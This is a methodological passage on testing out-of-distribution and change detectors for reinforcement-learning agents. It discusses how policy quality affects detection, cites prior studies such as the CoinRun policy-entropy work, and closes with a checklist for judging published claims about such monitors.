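As the policy improves, the blockage on the long route becomes easier to detect and the blockage on the short route harder. Testing only one of them would therefore give a misleading picture of how policy quality affects detection. If a robot took the worse route 90% of the time, the monitor's power to detect each blockage would be swapped relative to the converged policy, so the study should also include a poor but consistent policy.

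Researchers should record how often each policy reaches the states and actions that the change affects. *DARLING* (2026), which develops a learning agent that monitors its environment for changes, adds separate test episodes in which the agent picks actions uniformly at random. The paper's theory assumes that these episodes reach every relevant state often enough.

*OOD-RL-Bench* would be a practical starting point, because it loads the policy from a file that researchers could replace with an earlier copy. However, it scales the random noise and the regime switch to the spread of the readings in clean runs. An erratic early policy would probably produce a wider spread and so receive larger faults. Faults of a fixed size would make the comparison fairer. An early policy might also crash before the fault begins at step 166, so the fault would have to start sooner.

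The closest existing experiment, in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020), used the randomness of a policy's action choices to recognise unfamiliar levels of CoinRun, a video game. The researchers expected training to make these choices less random in familiar levels, so that high randomness would indicate an unfamiliar one. But the network saved after the first of 150 training updates did better than the final network, with a median AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.63. The researchers suggest that the early network responds to general features of the images, while the final one responds mainly to features that matter for playing well.

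This result concerns the detector, not the reference behaviour, because only the network that calculated the scores varied and trained policies produced all the game runs. Sedlmeier and colleagues also kept only the 8 of 40 policies whose return reached the maximum, and discarded 32 of the kind needed to test reference quality.

Other evidence is less direct. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed agents throughout training, but mainly to compare ways of estimating uncertainty. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured detection while agents were learning Atari games and found no strong correlation between an agent's total reward and detection ability. This fits the idea that a monitor can work well even if the agent performs poorly, but the policies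 were still changing during the measurements. Lee and Shim varied the policy in the maze, but they probably altered the maze differently for each policy.

### Checking a published claim

A reader can check a claim about a monitor with these questions:

1. Did the researchers use the same frozen policy before and after the change?
2. Did they count false alarms in unchanged runs that had no part in fitting the detector or setting the threshold?
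3. Do they give the false alarm rate per episode or per stated period, and not just per step?
4. Do the detection rate, the delay and the false alarm rate all come from the same threshold, and how do missed changes count towards the delay?
5. Did they compare scores with clean scores from the same time in an episode?
6. Did the policy receive the faulty readings or feel the effects of the fault?
7. How large was the change, and what happened with a smaller one?
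8. How many separate runs, environments and policies did they use, and did any of the policies perform poorly?
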